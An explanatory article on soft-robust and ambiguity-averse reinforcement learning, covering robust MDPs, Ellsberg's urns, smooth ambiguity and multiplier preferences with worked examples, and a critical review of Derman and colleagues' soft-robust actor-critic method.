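# Soft-robust and ambiguity-averse reinforcement learning

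## Acting when several models of the environment are plausible

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. Soft-robust and ambiguity-averse reinforcement learning concerns an agent that has several plausible models of its environment and does not know which is correct. The two older approaches to this problem are to plan for the average of the models and to plan for the worst of them. Both build on the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of sequential choice.

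### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. At each step the agent observes the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves at random to a next state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and it does not depend on earlier states or actions. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The simplest policies assign one action to each state, while more elaborate ones randomize or use the whole history. The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, with a reward t steps from the start multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π when the transition probabilities are P.

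If the agent knows P, it can find the best policy by solving the Bellman equation for v(s), the highest expected return obtainable from state s:

v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ], summing over next states s′

In the equation, the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, under the best available action. A computer can find v by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that the solution yields a single policy that is best from every starting state and needs neither memory nor randomization.

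In practice, P has to be estimated from a limited record of past transitions. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, warn that if we solve the MDP as if the observed frequencies were exact, the resulting policy can be very sensitive to small errors in the estimates. A more careful approach is to keep every P that fits the data reasonably well, such as every P whose entries lie within some margin of the observed frequencies, with a wider margin for transitions that are rare in the record. Each complete hypothesis about the transition probabilities is a model, and the plausible ones form the model set. The agent may also assign probabilities to the models. These model weights start as a prior and change as data come in, and averaging the transition probabilities under them gives a single mean model.

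### Risk and ambiguity

An agent that considers several models plausible is uncertain in two ways. It faces risk because the next state is random even under a single model, and it faces ambiguity because it doesn't know which model is true. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction between uncertainty that numerical probabilities can represent and uncertainty that they cannot, but sceptics doubted that the distinction affected how people act. Daniel Ellsberg proposed a simple test of whether it did in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

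Urn I contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Urn II contains exactly 50 of each. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball of that colour comes out of the chosen urn. Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn. But most would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and likewise for black. No probability of drawing red from Urn I fits both preferences, because the first implies that the probability of red is below one half, the second implies the same for black, and the two probabilities must add up to one.

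Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, though a nearly identical experiment by Chipman supported them. A number of people stood by their choices after working through the axioms of rational choice that those choices violate, which is more telling than their first answers. These people included L. J. Savage, who wrote the axioms.

Urn I has 101 possible compositions, and each is a model of the environment. If the agent weights them evenly, the mean model has 50 red balls and 50 black, the same as Urn II. An ambiguity-neutral agent ranks its options by their plain average over the model weights, so it is indifferent between the two urns. This rule therefore does not explain the preference of Ellsberg's majority.

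### The average and the worst case

The first of the two extreme rules, the ambiguity-neutral one, picks the policy π that maximizes Σ b_i R(π, P_i), where b_i is the weight of model P_i. The second ignores the weights and picks the policy that maximizes the minimum of R(π, P) over the model set. An MDP with a model set and this objective is called a robust MDP. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe it as a game in which the agent picks actions and an imaginary adversary, usually called nature, picks the transition probabilities that hurt the agent most.

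Averaging over models can lead an agent to accept a risk of disaster. For example, with twenty equally weighted models, a policy might have an expected return of 100 under nineteen of them and −1,000 under the twentieth. Its average is 45, so an ambiguity-neutral agent prefers it to a policy that earns 40 under every model. This is a good choice over many separate problems, each with its own draw of the true model, but an agent that faces only one environment once has a one-in-twenty chance of an expected return of −1,000.

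The worst-case rule picks the safe policy here. If an analyst builds the model set from data so that it contains the true model with probability 95%, then with at least that probability, the robust policy's return in the true model will be no lower than its worst-case return over the set. Grand-Clément sets this result as an exercise.

Under a worst-case rule, the agent's choice may depend on a single model that hardly anyone believes. Suppose someone draws two balls from Ellsberg's Urn I, replacing each, and gets one red and one black. This rules out only the all-red and all-black urns. The worst remaining composition for a bet on red has one red ball in 100, so the worst-case value of the bet is $1. An agent that began with equal weights on all the compositions now gives that one a weight of about 0.06%. When Ellsberg described such a sample to people, they became somewhat less reluctant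 to draw from Urn I, but would still pay much less for it than for Urn II. Intermediate rules try to capture this combination of responding to evidence and discounting for ambiguity, which neither extreme rule produces.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives a second example. An agent earns rewards only in the second of two states. One action takes it there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is unknown and lies between 0 and 0.5. The second action is better for every ξ above zero. But at ξ = 0 neither action reaches the second state, so every policy has a worst-case return of zero, and maximizing worst-case return gives no reason to take the better action. Abate and colleagues also question modeling the environment as an adversary, because the wind a drone flies in, for example, may be uncertain but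 does not depend on the drone's policy.

### Fixed and redrawn models

Neither rule specifies how long the unknown model applies. For example, a doctor sees a patient every month and prescribes drug A or drug B. One drug works and the other does nothing, and the doctor has no idea which. A good month is worth 1, a bad month is worth 0, and each month counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

If the patient's response never changes, the doctor should choose a drug by coin flip in the first month and from then on prescribe the one that works. The expected return is 0.5 for the first month and 9 for the remaining months combined, or 9.5 in total, whichever drug is the right one. A doctor who flips a coin every month and ignores the results gets only 5. This case is fixed-model uncertainty, which papers often call static. The example is modelled on one that Grand-Clément uses to show that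 the best policy against a fixed unknown model may have to depend on history, because history reveals the model.

Suppose that the patient's response changes every month, with even chances and independently of the month before. Last month's result then doesn't help the doctor, and every policy has an expected return of 5. This is redrawn-model uncertainty, or dynamic uncertainty. Grand-Clément proves more generally that when the transition probabilities are redrawn at random at each step and the agent does not see the draw, the expected return depends only on the mean model. The problem is then an ordinary MDP, and the ambiguity becomes risk. If an adversary sets the response each month instead of drawing it at random, the doctor can guarantee an expected return of 5 by flipping the coin, and no policy guarantees more.

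Averaging returns over models is not the same as averaging the models first, though the two are easy to confuse. In the same example, with a fixed response and even weights, the best policy has an average return of 9.5 over the two models. Planning in the mean model, where each drug works half the time, gives 5 because it leaves out everything the agent could learn.

### Rectangular model sets

An ordinary MDP is easy to solve because the agent can choose its action in each state separately. For the worst-case rule to work the same way, the adversary must also be able to choose separately in each state. A model set is rectangular if the adversary can choose each state's transition probabilities independently of every other state's. In the stricter version, the adversary's choices are also independent across the actions within a state.

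Given a rectangular set, fix the agent's policy and look at the problem from the adversary's side. In each state the adversary picks one of the permitted sets of transition probabilities, and its aim is to make the agent's return small. That is itself an MDP, with the adversary as the decision maker, so a Bellman equation holds for it. Putting the agent's choice back in gives the robust Bellman equation:

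v(s) = max over the agent's mix of actions in s, min over the permitted transitions out of s, of the expected r + γ v(s′)

Each application shrinks the error by a factor of γ, as before. One fixed action per state is enough under the stricter version, but the agent may need to randomize under the looser one, as the coin-flipping doctor does. The choice between the versions matters because an adversary that could set each drug's effect separately would make both drugs fail, and the doctor could guarantee nothing.

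Without rectangularity the robust problem is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every instance quickly would also solve a huge class of other problems for which no fast method is known. Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, in which the agent has no decisions to make. Take n states joined by one-way links, with a reward of 1 for each visit to the starting state. The adversary assigns probabilities to the links so that those leading into each state sum to one, as do those leading out. Its aim is to keep the agent away from the start for as long as possible. The expected time to return is at most n steps, and the agent's return can fall to its theoretical minimum, 1/(1 − γ^n), only if the links contain a tour that passes through every state exactly once. Computing the worst case therefore determines whether such a tour exists, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem,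 a classic NP-hard problem. The condition on incoming probabilities makes the worst case hard to compute because it ties the adversary's choices at different states together. The model set in the proof is convex (it contains every mixture of its members), so convexity alone does not make the problem easier.

The problem can be hard even with a small set of models. If the model stays fixed, finding the policy with the best worst-case return over just two models is NP-hard in general, and so is finding the policy with the best equally weighted average return. Optimizing the average is much easier if the model is redrawn at every step, because it is then enough to solve the mean model.

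Rectangularity makes the robust problem tractable but adds pessimism. In an example from Grand-Clément, the agent acts once and is equally likely to start in either of two states. The average rewards in both states depend on one unknown number p between 0 and 1. In the first state, the agent's best action has an average reward of 1 − p. In the second, it can take 0 for certain or a gamble with an average reward of 2p − 1. If the adversary may treat the states separately, it sets p = 1 in the first and p = 0 in the second, and the agent can guarantee only 0. But if p must be the same in both states, an agent that takes the gamble with probability 1/2 earns 1/4 on average whatever p is, because a value of p that lowers its reward in one state raises it in the other. Goyal and Grand-Clément make the same objection about applications in which a few common factors drive the transitions in many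 states. They propose sets in which the adversary chooses the factors independently, and efficient methods for such sets exist under an added assumption about the rewards. However, *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in full generality, rectangular sets are the only ones for which a Bellman-type recursion solves the robust problem.

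Adding models to the set can also remove the worst-case benefit of learning. Suppose the patient's response is fixed, but the doctor also allows for every model between the original two, in which drug A works with probability p each month and drug B with probability 1 − p. The worst of these is p = 1/2, where the drugs are equally good and the doctor learns nothing useful from experience. The best guarantee drops from 9.5 to 5, which the doctor can achieve by flipping a coin every month. Grand-Clément proves that for any closed, convex, rectangular set of models, some policy that ignores history does as well in the worst case as any policy that learns.

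## Decision rules between averaging and the worst case

An agent that responds to evidence but still discounts for ambiguity needs a rule between averaging and the worst case. Economists have proposed many such rules, and *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) surveys about a dozen families of them. A small example is enough to compare the ones that matter here.

An agent assigns weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three models. It chooses between a gamble and a safe action. The gamble's expected return is 10 under the first model, 4 under the second and −20 under the third, while the safe action returns 3 under all of them. The gamble's average return is 0.6 · 10 + 0.3 · 4 + 0.1 · (−20) = 5.2, which is more than 3, so an ambiguity-neutral agent takes the gamble. A worst-case agent compares −20 with 3 and takes the safe action. In the formulas below, b_i is the weight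 of model i and R_i is the expected return of the policy under that model.

### Alpha-maxmin

The simplest compromise looks only at the best and the worst model. Alpha-maxmin gives weight α to the worst and 1 − α to the best:

value = α · min R_i + (1 − α) · max R_i

With α = 1 this is the worst-case rule, and with α = 0 the agent assumes the best model. The gamble is worth −20α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 30α, which is more than the safe action's value of 3 when α is below 7/30, or about 0.233. Above that threshold, the agent chooses the safe action.

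The formula does not include the model weights, so if new data cut the weight of the third model from 0.1 to 0.001, the agent would still switch at 0.233. But if the analyst dropped that model from the set, the gamble would be worth at least 4 for every α and the agent would always take it. The choice can therefore depend on whether the analyst includes a very unlikely model.

### Smooth ambiguity

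Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that uses every model and its weight. The agent applies an increasing function φ to each model's expected return and then averages the results:

value = Σ b_i φ(R_i)

If φ is a straight line, the agent ranks policies by their average return across the models. If φ is concave, meaning that its slope falls as returns rise, a return 10 below the average hurts more than a return 10 above it helps. The agent then prefers policies whose returns vary little from model to model. For example, any agent with a strictly concave φ would rather have a return of 5.2 under all three models than take the gamble. The full rule also applies a utility function to the outcomes within each model to represent the agent's attitude to risk. The formula above assumes a risk-neutral agent, as in standard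 reinforcement learning.

The smooth rule represents the agent's beliefs and its dislike of ambiguity separately, with the weights b_i for beliefs and φ for the dislike. The worst-case rule combines the two in its model set. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, point out that a larger model set can mean either that the decision maker knows less or that it is more cautious. In a 2002 working paper, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji describe a problem for which this matters. An economist wants to know how the best contract between two parties changes when one becomes more averse to ambiguity while both keep the same beliefs about output. Under the smooth rule, the economist changes only that party's φ. Under the worst-case rule, the economist would have to change the party's model set, and no known result showed how to do that while holding the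 beliefs fixed.

One reason for an agent to be more careful about model weights than about ordinary odds is that the weights are often guesses. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine a decision maker who assigns a 20% chance to a particular expert being the best informed. That estimate is much less firm than a 20% chance in a lottery with known odds, so the decision maker may want to act on it more cautiously. Klibanoff and colleagues accept that it is debatable whether a rational person should behave this way.

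The version of the rule that researchers can compute with most easily has an exponential φ:

φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ)

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the exponential rule as the case of constant ambiguity aversion, in which adding the same amount to every policy's return under every model leaves the agent's choices unchanged. The temperature θ has the same units as the return, so an analyst who multiplies all rewards by 100 must also multiply θ by 100 to keep the agent's behaviour the same.

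An average of exponentials is hard to interpret, but undoing φ turns it back into a return. The result is the entropic value:

V = −θ ln Σ b_i exp(−R_i/θ)

V is the certain return that the agent considers as good as the policy. For the gamble at θ = 10, the three exponentials are about 0.37, 0.67 and 7.39. Their weighted sum is about 1.161, so V = −10 · ln 1.161 ≈ −1.49. The third model has a tenth of the weight but contributes 64% of the sum. The safe action is worth 3 at every θ, so the agent chooses it at θ = 10. At θ = 50 the gamble is worth 4.31, so the agent chooses the gamble. The choice switches near θ = 23.3.

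### Multiplier preferences

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent reached the same formula from an idea in robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to work even when the model of the system is somewhat wrong. They brought the idea into economics in 2001. Their decision maker has a best guess at the probabilities but does not fully trust it. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes the rule as a game in which the decision maker picks an option and nature then picks probabilities to make it turn out badly. Nature may pick any probabilities, but its penalty is larger for those farther from the best guess.

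The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the best guess consists of the model weights b and the adversary picks weights q, then

KL(q‖b) = Σ q_i ln(q_i / b_i)

The divergence is zero when q equals b and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q gives any weight to a model whose original weight is zero, so the adversary can never use a model that the agent has ruled out. The multiplier rule values a policy at

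min over q of [ Σ q_i R_i + θ KL(q‖b) ]

Here θ is the penalty for each unit of divergence. A large θ means that the agent trusts its weights, because the penalty limits the adversary to small changes to them.

This minimum is equal to the entropic value, and the proof takes a few lines. Write Z for Σ b_i exp(−R_i/θ), the sum inside the logarithm of the entropic value, and define the weights

q*_i = b_i exp(−R_i/θ) / Z

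These are the original weights, tilted exponentially towards models with low returns and divided by Z so that they sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R_i = −θ ln Z − θ ln(q*_i / b_i). Now substitute this for R_i in the adversary's objective, for any choice of q. The terms containing b_i cancel, leaving

Σ q_i R_i + θ KL(q‖b) = −θ ln Z + θ KL(q‖q*)

The term −θ ln Z does not depend on the adversary's choice of q. The other term is never negative and is zero only when q equals the tilted weights q*. The adversary therefore does best by choosing q*, and the minimum is −θ ln Z, the entropic value.

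An agent with an exponential φ thus behaves exactly as if an adversary could change the agent's beliefs but incurred a penalty for doing so. Bariletto and Ho (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the same equivalence in statistical learning, where the signs are reversed because the aim is to minimize a loss. Strzalecki proves that only exponential and linear φ allow a description in which each alternative belief has a fixed penalty.

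In the example at θ = 10, the adversary moves the weights from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.19, 0.17 and 0.64, which lowers the gamble's expected return from 5.2 to −10.14. The divergence between the two sets of weights is 0.865, so the penalty is 10 × 0.865 = 8.65 and the penalized value is −10.14 + 8.65 = −1.49. The table shows the same calculation at other temperatures.

| θ | Adversary's weights | Expected return under those weights | Penalty | Value of the gamble | Choice |
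|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 | −20.00 | 2.30 | −17.70 | Safe action |
| 10 | 0.19, 0.17, 0.64 | −10.14 | 8.65 | −1.49 | Safe action |
| 23.3 | 0.44, 0.29, 0.27 | 0.23 | 2.77 | 3.00 | Either |
| 50 | 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 | 3.31 | 1.00 | 4.31 | Gamble |
| No limit | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 5.20 | 0.00 | 5.20 | Gamble |

The tilted weights change with the policy the agent is evaluating, so they are not its beliefs about the environment. When the agent evaluates the safe action, the adversary gains nothing by changing the weights and leaves them at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

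### How the temperature and the weights affect the choice

As θ approaches zero, the entropic value approaches the return under the worst model, whatever positive weight that model has. Z is at least as large as the worst model's own term, b_worst · exp(−R_worst/θ), and no larger than exp(−R_worst/θ). Taking logarithms shows that V lies between R_worst and R_worst + θ ln(1/b_worst). For the gamble, these bounds are −20 and −20 + 2.30θ, so V approaches −20 as θ falls to zero.

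As θ grows without limit, so does the penalty for any change to the weights, and the value approaches the plain average. For large θ, V is close to the average minus 1/(2θ) times the variance of the return across models. The variance for the gamble is 77.76, so at θ = 500 the approximation gives 5.12, which matches the exact value to two decimal places. For moderate θ, the approximation overvalues gambles with a rare, severe loss. At θ = 10, for example, it gives 1.31, while the exact value is −1.49.

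Between the limits, the weights affect the agent's choice. Suppose again that data cut the third model's weight to 0.001 and the second model's weight rises by the same amount. At a temperature of θ = 10, the gamble's value rises from −1.49 to 7.02, and the agent now takes it. At θ = 1, the value is still −13.1. An agent with a very low temperature needs far more evidence against a disastrous model before it stops acting on that model.

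The same contrast appears with Ellsberg's Urn I, where the ratio of red to black balls is unknown. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to all 101 compositions and values money in proportion to its amount. It values a $100 bet on red from Urn II, where half the balls are red, at $50. An entropic agent with θ = $20 values the same bet on Urn I at about $32, as does an alpha-maxmin agent with α = 0.68. Both therefore prefer Urn II, as most people do. After a sample of one red and one black ball, drawn with replacement, the entropic agent values the bet on Urn I at about $38. The alpha-maxmin agent's value rises by only 36 cents, because the sample rules out only the two most extreme compositions. The entropic agent is closer to the people Ellsberg described, whose reluctance to bet on Urn I shrank after such a sample but did not disappear.

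An analyst can limit the adversary's divergence instead of penalizing it. Hansen and Sargent also defined this version, which Strzalecki calls constraint preferences, but economists mostly use the penalty in applications because it is easier to work with. In the example, the adversary would choose the same weights with a limit of 0.865 as at θ = 10, but the gamble would be worth −10.14 instead of −1.49 because no penalty is added to its value. The two versions can also lead agents to make different choices. Even if the analyst sets the penalty and the limit so that the adversary chooses the same weights for one policy, the weights can differ between the two versions for another policy.

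Rules that penalize beliefs and rules that limit them both belong to the family of variational preferences, which Fabio Maccheroni and coauthors described in 2006. In this family, the value of an option is the minimum, over beliefs q, of its expected return plus a penalty c(q), and the decision maker picks the option with the highest value. The worst-case rule sets the penalty to zero for beliefs inside a set and to infinity for beliefs outside it. A KL penalty rises gradually instead of jumping at a boundary.

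### Distrust of model weights and distrust of each model

So far the adversary has changed the weights over models. It could instead keep the weights fixed and change the next-state probabilities within each model. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, separate the two concerns. A decision maker may doubt the prior over a family of models, or may accept the prior but suspect that every model in the family is slightly wrong. They also argue that the axioms of Maccheroni and coauthors and of Strzalecki represent doubt about the prior when the unknown state is the parameter of a statistical model. The original 2001 work was about models being wrong.

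Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, start from a way of splitting the divergence for an unknown parameter and a future observation. In the notation used here, if the adversary replaces the weights b with q and each model's next-state probabilities P_i with P̂_i, the total divergence is

KL(q‖b) + Σ q_i KL(P̂_i‖P_i)

An analyst can set separate penalties for changing the weights on the models (θ-across) and for changing the probabilities inside a model (θ-within). If the two penalties are equal, the adversary can direct its changes wherever they do the most harm.

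The two penalties produce different agents. Suppose the gamble returns 10, 4 or −20, depending only on the model. In place of the safe action, the agent can bet on a fair coin that returns 23 or −17 under every model, for an average of 3.

An agent with θ-across = 10 that fully trusts each model's probabilities values the coin at 3, since all the models agree about it. It values the gamble at −1.49, so it picks the coin. An agent with θ-within = 10 that fully trusts its weights imagines an adversary loading the coin, so it values the coin at −10 · ln(½e^(−2.3) + ½e^(1.7)) ≈ −10.25. The gamble has no randomness within a model for the adversary to exploit, so the agent values it at the plain average of 5.2 and picks it. Although both agents use a KL penalty with the same temperature, the first avoids ambiguity and accepts risk, while the second does the opposite.

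### Three meanings of "soft-robust"

The name "soft robust" comes from Aharon Ben-Tal, Dimitris Bertsimas and David Brown, who published *A soft robust model for optimization under ambiguity* in 2010. Standard robust optimization guarantees a single level of performance for every probability distribution in a set and nothing outside it. The soft robust model instead lets the guarantee weaken gradually. It uses a family of sets Q(ε) that grow with ε and, for every ε, requires an expected return of at least v − ε under every distribution in Q(ε).

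According to the survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), this model becomes Hansen and Sargent's multiplier rule if the sets are defined by relative entropy, another name for KL divergence. Let Q(ε) contain every q for which θ KL(q‖b) is at most ε. The guarantee then holds for every ε exactly when Σ q_i R_i is at least v − θ KL(q‖b) for every q. It therefore allows lower expected returns under distributions farther from the best guess b. The highest v that satisfies this condition is the minimum of Σ q_i R_i + θ KL(q‖b) over q, which is the entropic value. For the gamble at θ = 10, this value is −1.49.

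Reinforcement learning researchers have since used the name for three different objectives:

- **An average over models.** Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, fix a probability distribution over the model set and define the soft-robust objective as the average return under it. With the weights in the example, the gamble is worth 5.2. The agent is ambiguity-neutral, and it becomes more cautious only if the analyst puts more weight on the pessimistic models.
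- **A mix of the average and the tail.** Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, combine the average over models with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a stated worst fraction of them. If the two parts count equally and the tail is the worst 10% of models, the gamble is worth ½ · 5.2 + ½ · (−20) = −7.4.
- **A penalized adversary.** Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, start from one nominal model and let an adversary change its next-state probabilities at every step, for a price. If the gamble's three returns are the values of three next states with nominal probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the penalty is KL with θ = 10, the gamble is worth −1.49 before discounting. The 0.1 is now the chance of a bad outcome within a single model, where before it was the weight of a bad model.

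The penalized adversary is closest to the original idea of soft robustness. Zhang and colleagues take the term from robust optimization, where it refers to penalizing the adversary's actions, and they recommend the approach when the analyst has no explicit model set to start from. If their penalty is zero up to a certain distance and infinite beyond it, the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP. Lobo and colleagues also credit Ben-Tal and coauthors for their criterion, a weighted sum of the mean and the tail, but Ben-Tal and coauthors defined soft robustness differently. Derman and colleagues do not cite the Ben-Tal paper, and their objective has no adversary.

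Different meanings of "soft-robust" can appear in the same experiment. Lobo and colleagues tested their soft-robust method on a simulated cancer treatment problem and compared it with other methods, including a "soft-robust" algorithm based on Derman and colleagues' objective, which does not account separately for the worst models.

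## Soft robustness as averaging over models

Derman and colleagues developed their soft-robust method because worst-case planning can make an agent too cautious. In their example, a person can either found a startup, which may end in a fortune or in bankruptcy, or teach in a school for low pay and almost no risk. A worst-case planner would choose teaching even if the startup is promising. They call an agent aggressive if it plans only for one nominal model (a single best estimate). They wanted an agent whose behaviour falls between these two extremes.

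### The objective and its attitude to ambiguity

The method scores a policy by its average reward per step over a very long run, instead of by its discounted return. If J(π, P_i) is this average for policy π under model P_i, the soft-robust objective is

J̄(π) = Σ b_i J(π, P_i)

The analyst sets the weights b_i before training and keeps them fixed. Because the objective is a weighted average, the agent is ambiguity-neutral.

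Putting more weight on the pessimistic models makes the agent more cautious but not averse to ambiguity. Suppose the analyst shifts the weights for Ellsberg's Urn I, where the ratio of colours is unknown, until the mean model has 40 red balls and 60 black. The agent then prefers the evenly split Urn II for a bet on red but Urn I for a bet on black, while most people prefer Urn II for both.

An adversary with a KL penalty can produce the common preference because it picks different weights for each bet. Derman and colleagues note that their weights do not respond to the agent's rewards, and they leave an evolving adversary to future work. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) had already let an adversary choose the weights from a set of admissible distributions over models, so the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set. Derman and colleagues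 instead fix a single distribution.

### When averaging over models equals using the mean model

Derman and colleagues argue that J̄(π) equals the average reward of π in the mean model P̄. If so, an agent can optimize the objective by solving an ordinary MDP instead of evaluating every policy under every model, which would take a lot of computation.

Their argument relies on a state-by-state prior, which draws the transition probabilities of each state independently of those of other states. It starts from an equation that holds for every single model P:

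J(π, P) + V_P(s) = Σ π(a | s) · [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_P(s′) ], summing over actions a and next states s′

Here V_P(s) measures how much more total reward the agent collects starting from s than it would by earning the long-run average at every step. Averaging the equation over models leaves the average of a product, P(s′ | s, a) · V_P(s′), on the right-hand side. The proof replaces this average with the product of the two averages, on the grounds that the first factor depends on state s and the second on state s′. But V_P(s′) depends on every state the agent can reach from s′, including s if the agent can return there.

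A two-state chain shows that the replacement can fail. State A leads to B with probability p, which is 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, and otherwise back to A. State B leads to A with probability 0.5 and otherwise back to B. The agent makes no decisions and earns 1 for each step in B and nothing in A. Its long-run share of time in B is p/(p + 0.5), which is about 0.167 under the first model and 0.643 under the second. These average about 0.405, but the share in the mean model, where p is 0.5, is 0.5. Only the transitions out of A are uncertain, so the prior is independent across states, as the argument requires.

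The two factors in the product are correlated. Starting in B instead of A earns 1/(p + 0.5) more reward, which is about 1.67 when p is 0.1 and 0.71 when p is 0.9. The advantage is larger when p is small because B is then harder to return to. The average of p times this advantage is 0.405, while the product of their averages is 0.595.

In their appendix, Derman and colleagues add an assumption that makes the equality hold. They treat each visit to a state as a visit to a new state, with its own draw of the transition probabilities. In the chain, the agent then moves from A to B with probability 0.5 on every visit, whatever happened before, and its share of time in B is 0.5. If the model is fixed instead, the equality can fail, but it still holds if the agent can never visit a state twice, since it then uses each draw only once.

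Derman and colleagues say they use the "stationary model" of Xu and Mannor, a term that makes this assumption easy to miss. Grand-Clément explains that the distribution is stationary, while the parameters are redrawn from it at every step. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, use the same term for parameters that are chosen once and then kept fixed. They find that version attractive for statistical reasons but hard to solve, and they too treat repeated visits to a state as visits to different states.

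The difference can change which action looks best. Suppose the agent has a second action in A that leads to B with a known probability of 0.4, for a share of about 0.444. A planner that uses the mean model picks the uncertain action because it expects 0.5. If the model is fixed, that action earns 0.405 on average, less than the known action. An agent that can learn does better than either, with a long-run average of about 0.544, by trying the uncertain action for a while, keeping it if p turns out to be 0.9 and otherwise switching to the known action. Derman and colleagues' policies cannot do this because they depend only on the current state.

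Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, compared two methods for problems where the true model is fixed. One solves the mean model. The other, their own, keeps separate values for each model and adjusts the models' weights by state, because some models are more likely than others to have led the agent there. On a small pest-control problem, the mean model's policy had an average return of −2,147 on test models, against −1,067 for their method. The two did equally well on inventory management and HIV treatment problems. The mean model was faster to solve, taking 0.36 minutes on the pest-control problem against 5.39 for their method.

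### The actor-critic algorithm

Derman and colleagues' algorithm learns a policy, the actor, together with an estimate V̂(s) of how good each state is, the critic. The agent practises in the nominal model. After each step, the algorithm does four things:

1. It updates Ĵ, a running average of the rewards.
2. It computes the temporal-difference error, which measures how much better or worse the step went than the critic predicted.
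3. It adjusts the critic to reduce such errors.
4. It makes the action more likely if the error is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The soft robustness is all in the second step, where the error is

δ = r − Ĵ + Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′) − V̂(s)

An ordinary actor-critic algorithm uses V̂ of the state that the agent reached. The soft-robust version uses the expected value of the next state under the mean model, and a worst-case version uses the lowest expected value under any model in the set. For example, an action might lead to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0, with three equally weighted models putting the chance of the better state at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The ordinary algorithm then uses 10 or 0, depending on which state the agent reaches, while the soft-robust version uses 5 and the worst-case version uses 1.

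The convergence theorem covers a critic that is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. Such a critic can be slightly wrong even after unlimited training, which biases the policy updates. For any chosen distance, if this bias is small enough, the policy's parameters converge with probability one to within that distance of a local maximum of J̄. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent can get from any state to any other under every policy and model, and that the critic learns on a faster schedule than the actor. A local maximum may be far from the best policy, and the theorem gives no lower bound on the agent's reward under a bad model.

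The theorem also does not match the algorithm. The proof assumes that Ĵ is an unbiased estimate of J̄(π), which is true if the agent collects its data in the mean model, but the algorithm collects data in the nominal model. In the two-state chain, with p = 0.9 as the nominal model, Ĵ would approach 0.643, while the mean model's average reward is 0.5. The agent also visits states at their frequencies in the nominal model, while the formula for improving the policy weights them by their frequencies in the mean model. The proof does not correct for either difference.

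### The experiments

Derman and colleagues compared aggressive, soft-robust and worst-case agents on three tasks, training them all in the nominal model and then testing them under other models. They drew the soft-robust agents' model weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random numbers that sum to one. The weights therefore represented neither evidence about the models nor a chosen degree of caution.

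The first task is a version of the startup dilemma with one decision per episode. The agent picks one of three actions, all with the same probability of success. That probability is 0.8 in the nominal model, and the model set contains 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Derman and colleagues list two draws of the weights, which give mean success probabilities of 0.368 and 0.267. The table shows each action's average reward, calculated from the paper's reward values.

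| Action | Reward for success or failure | Nominal model (0.8) | First weights (0.368) | Second weights (0.267) | Worst model (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 100,000 or −100,000 | 60,000 | −26,400 | −46,600 | −80,000 |
| Intermediate | 5,000 or −100 | 3,980 | 1,777 | 1,262 | 410 |
| Teaching | 2,000 or 0 | 1,600 | 736 | 534 | 200 |

The aggressive agent did best in the nominal model and worse than the others when success was unlikely. The soft-robust agent's rewards during training were between those of the other two. Aversion to ambiguity played no part in this, because expected reward is linear in the success probability here, which makes averaging over models equivalent to using the mean model. An ordinary agent that believed the success probability to be 0.368 would make the same choice as the soft-robust agent. The intermediate action is best for any mean between about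 0.03 and 0.51, so even equal weights, which give a mean of 0.48, would lead to it.

The worst-case agent's result is harder to explain. Derman and colleagues report that it earned less than the soft-robust agent, but according to the table, the intermediate action is also the best choice under the worst model, so exact worst-case planning would give the same action as the soft-robust agent's. With these rewards, the gap must come from how the agents were trained.

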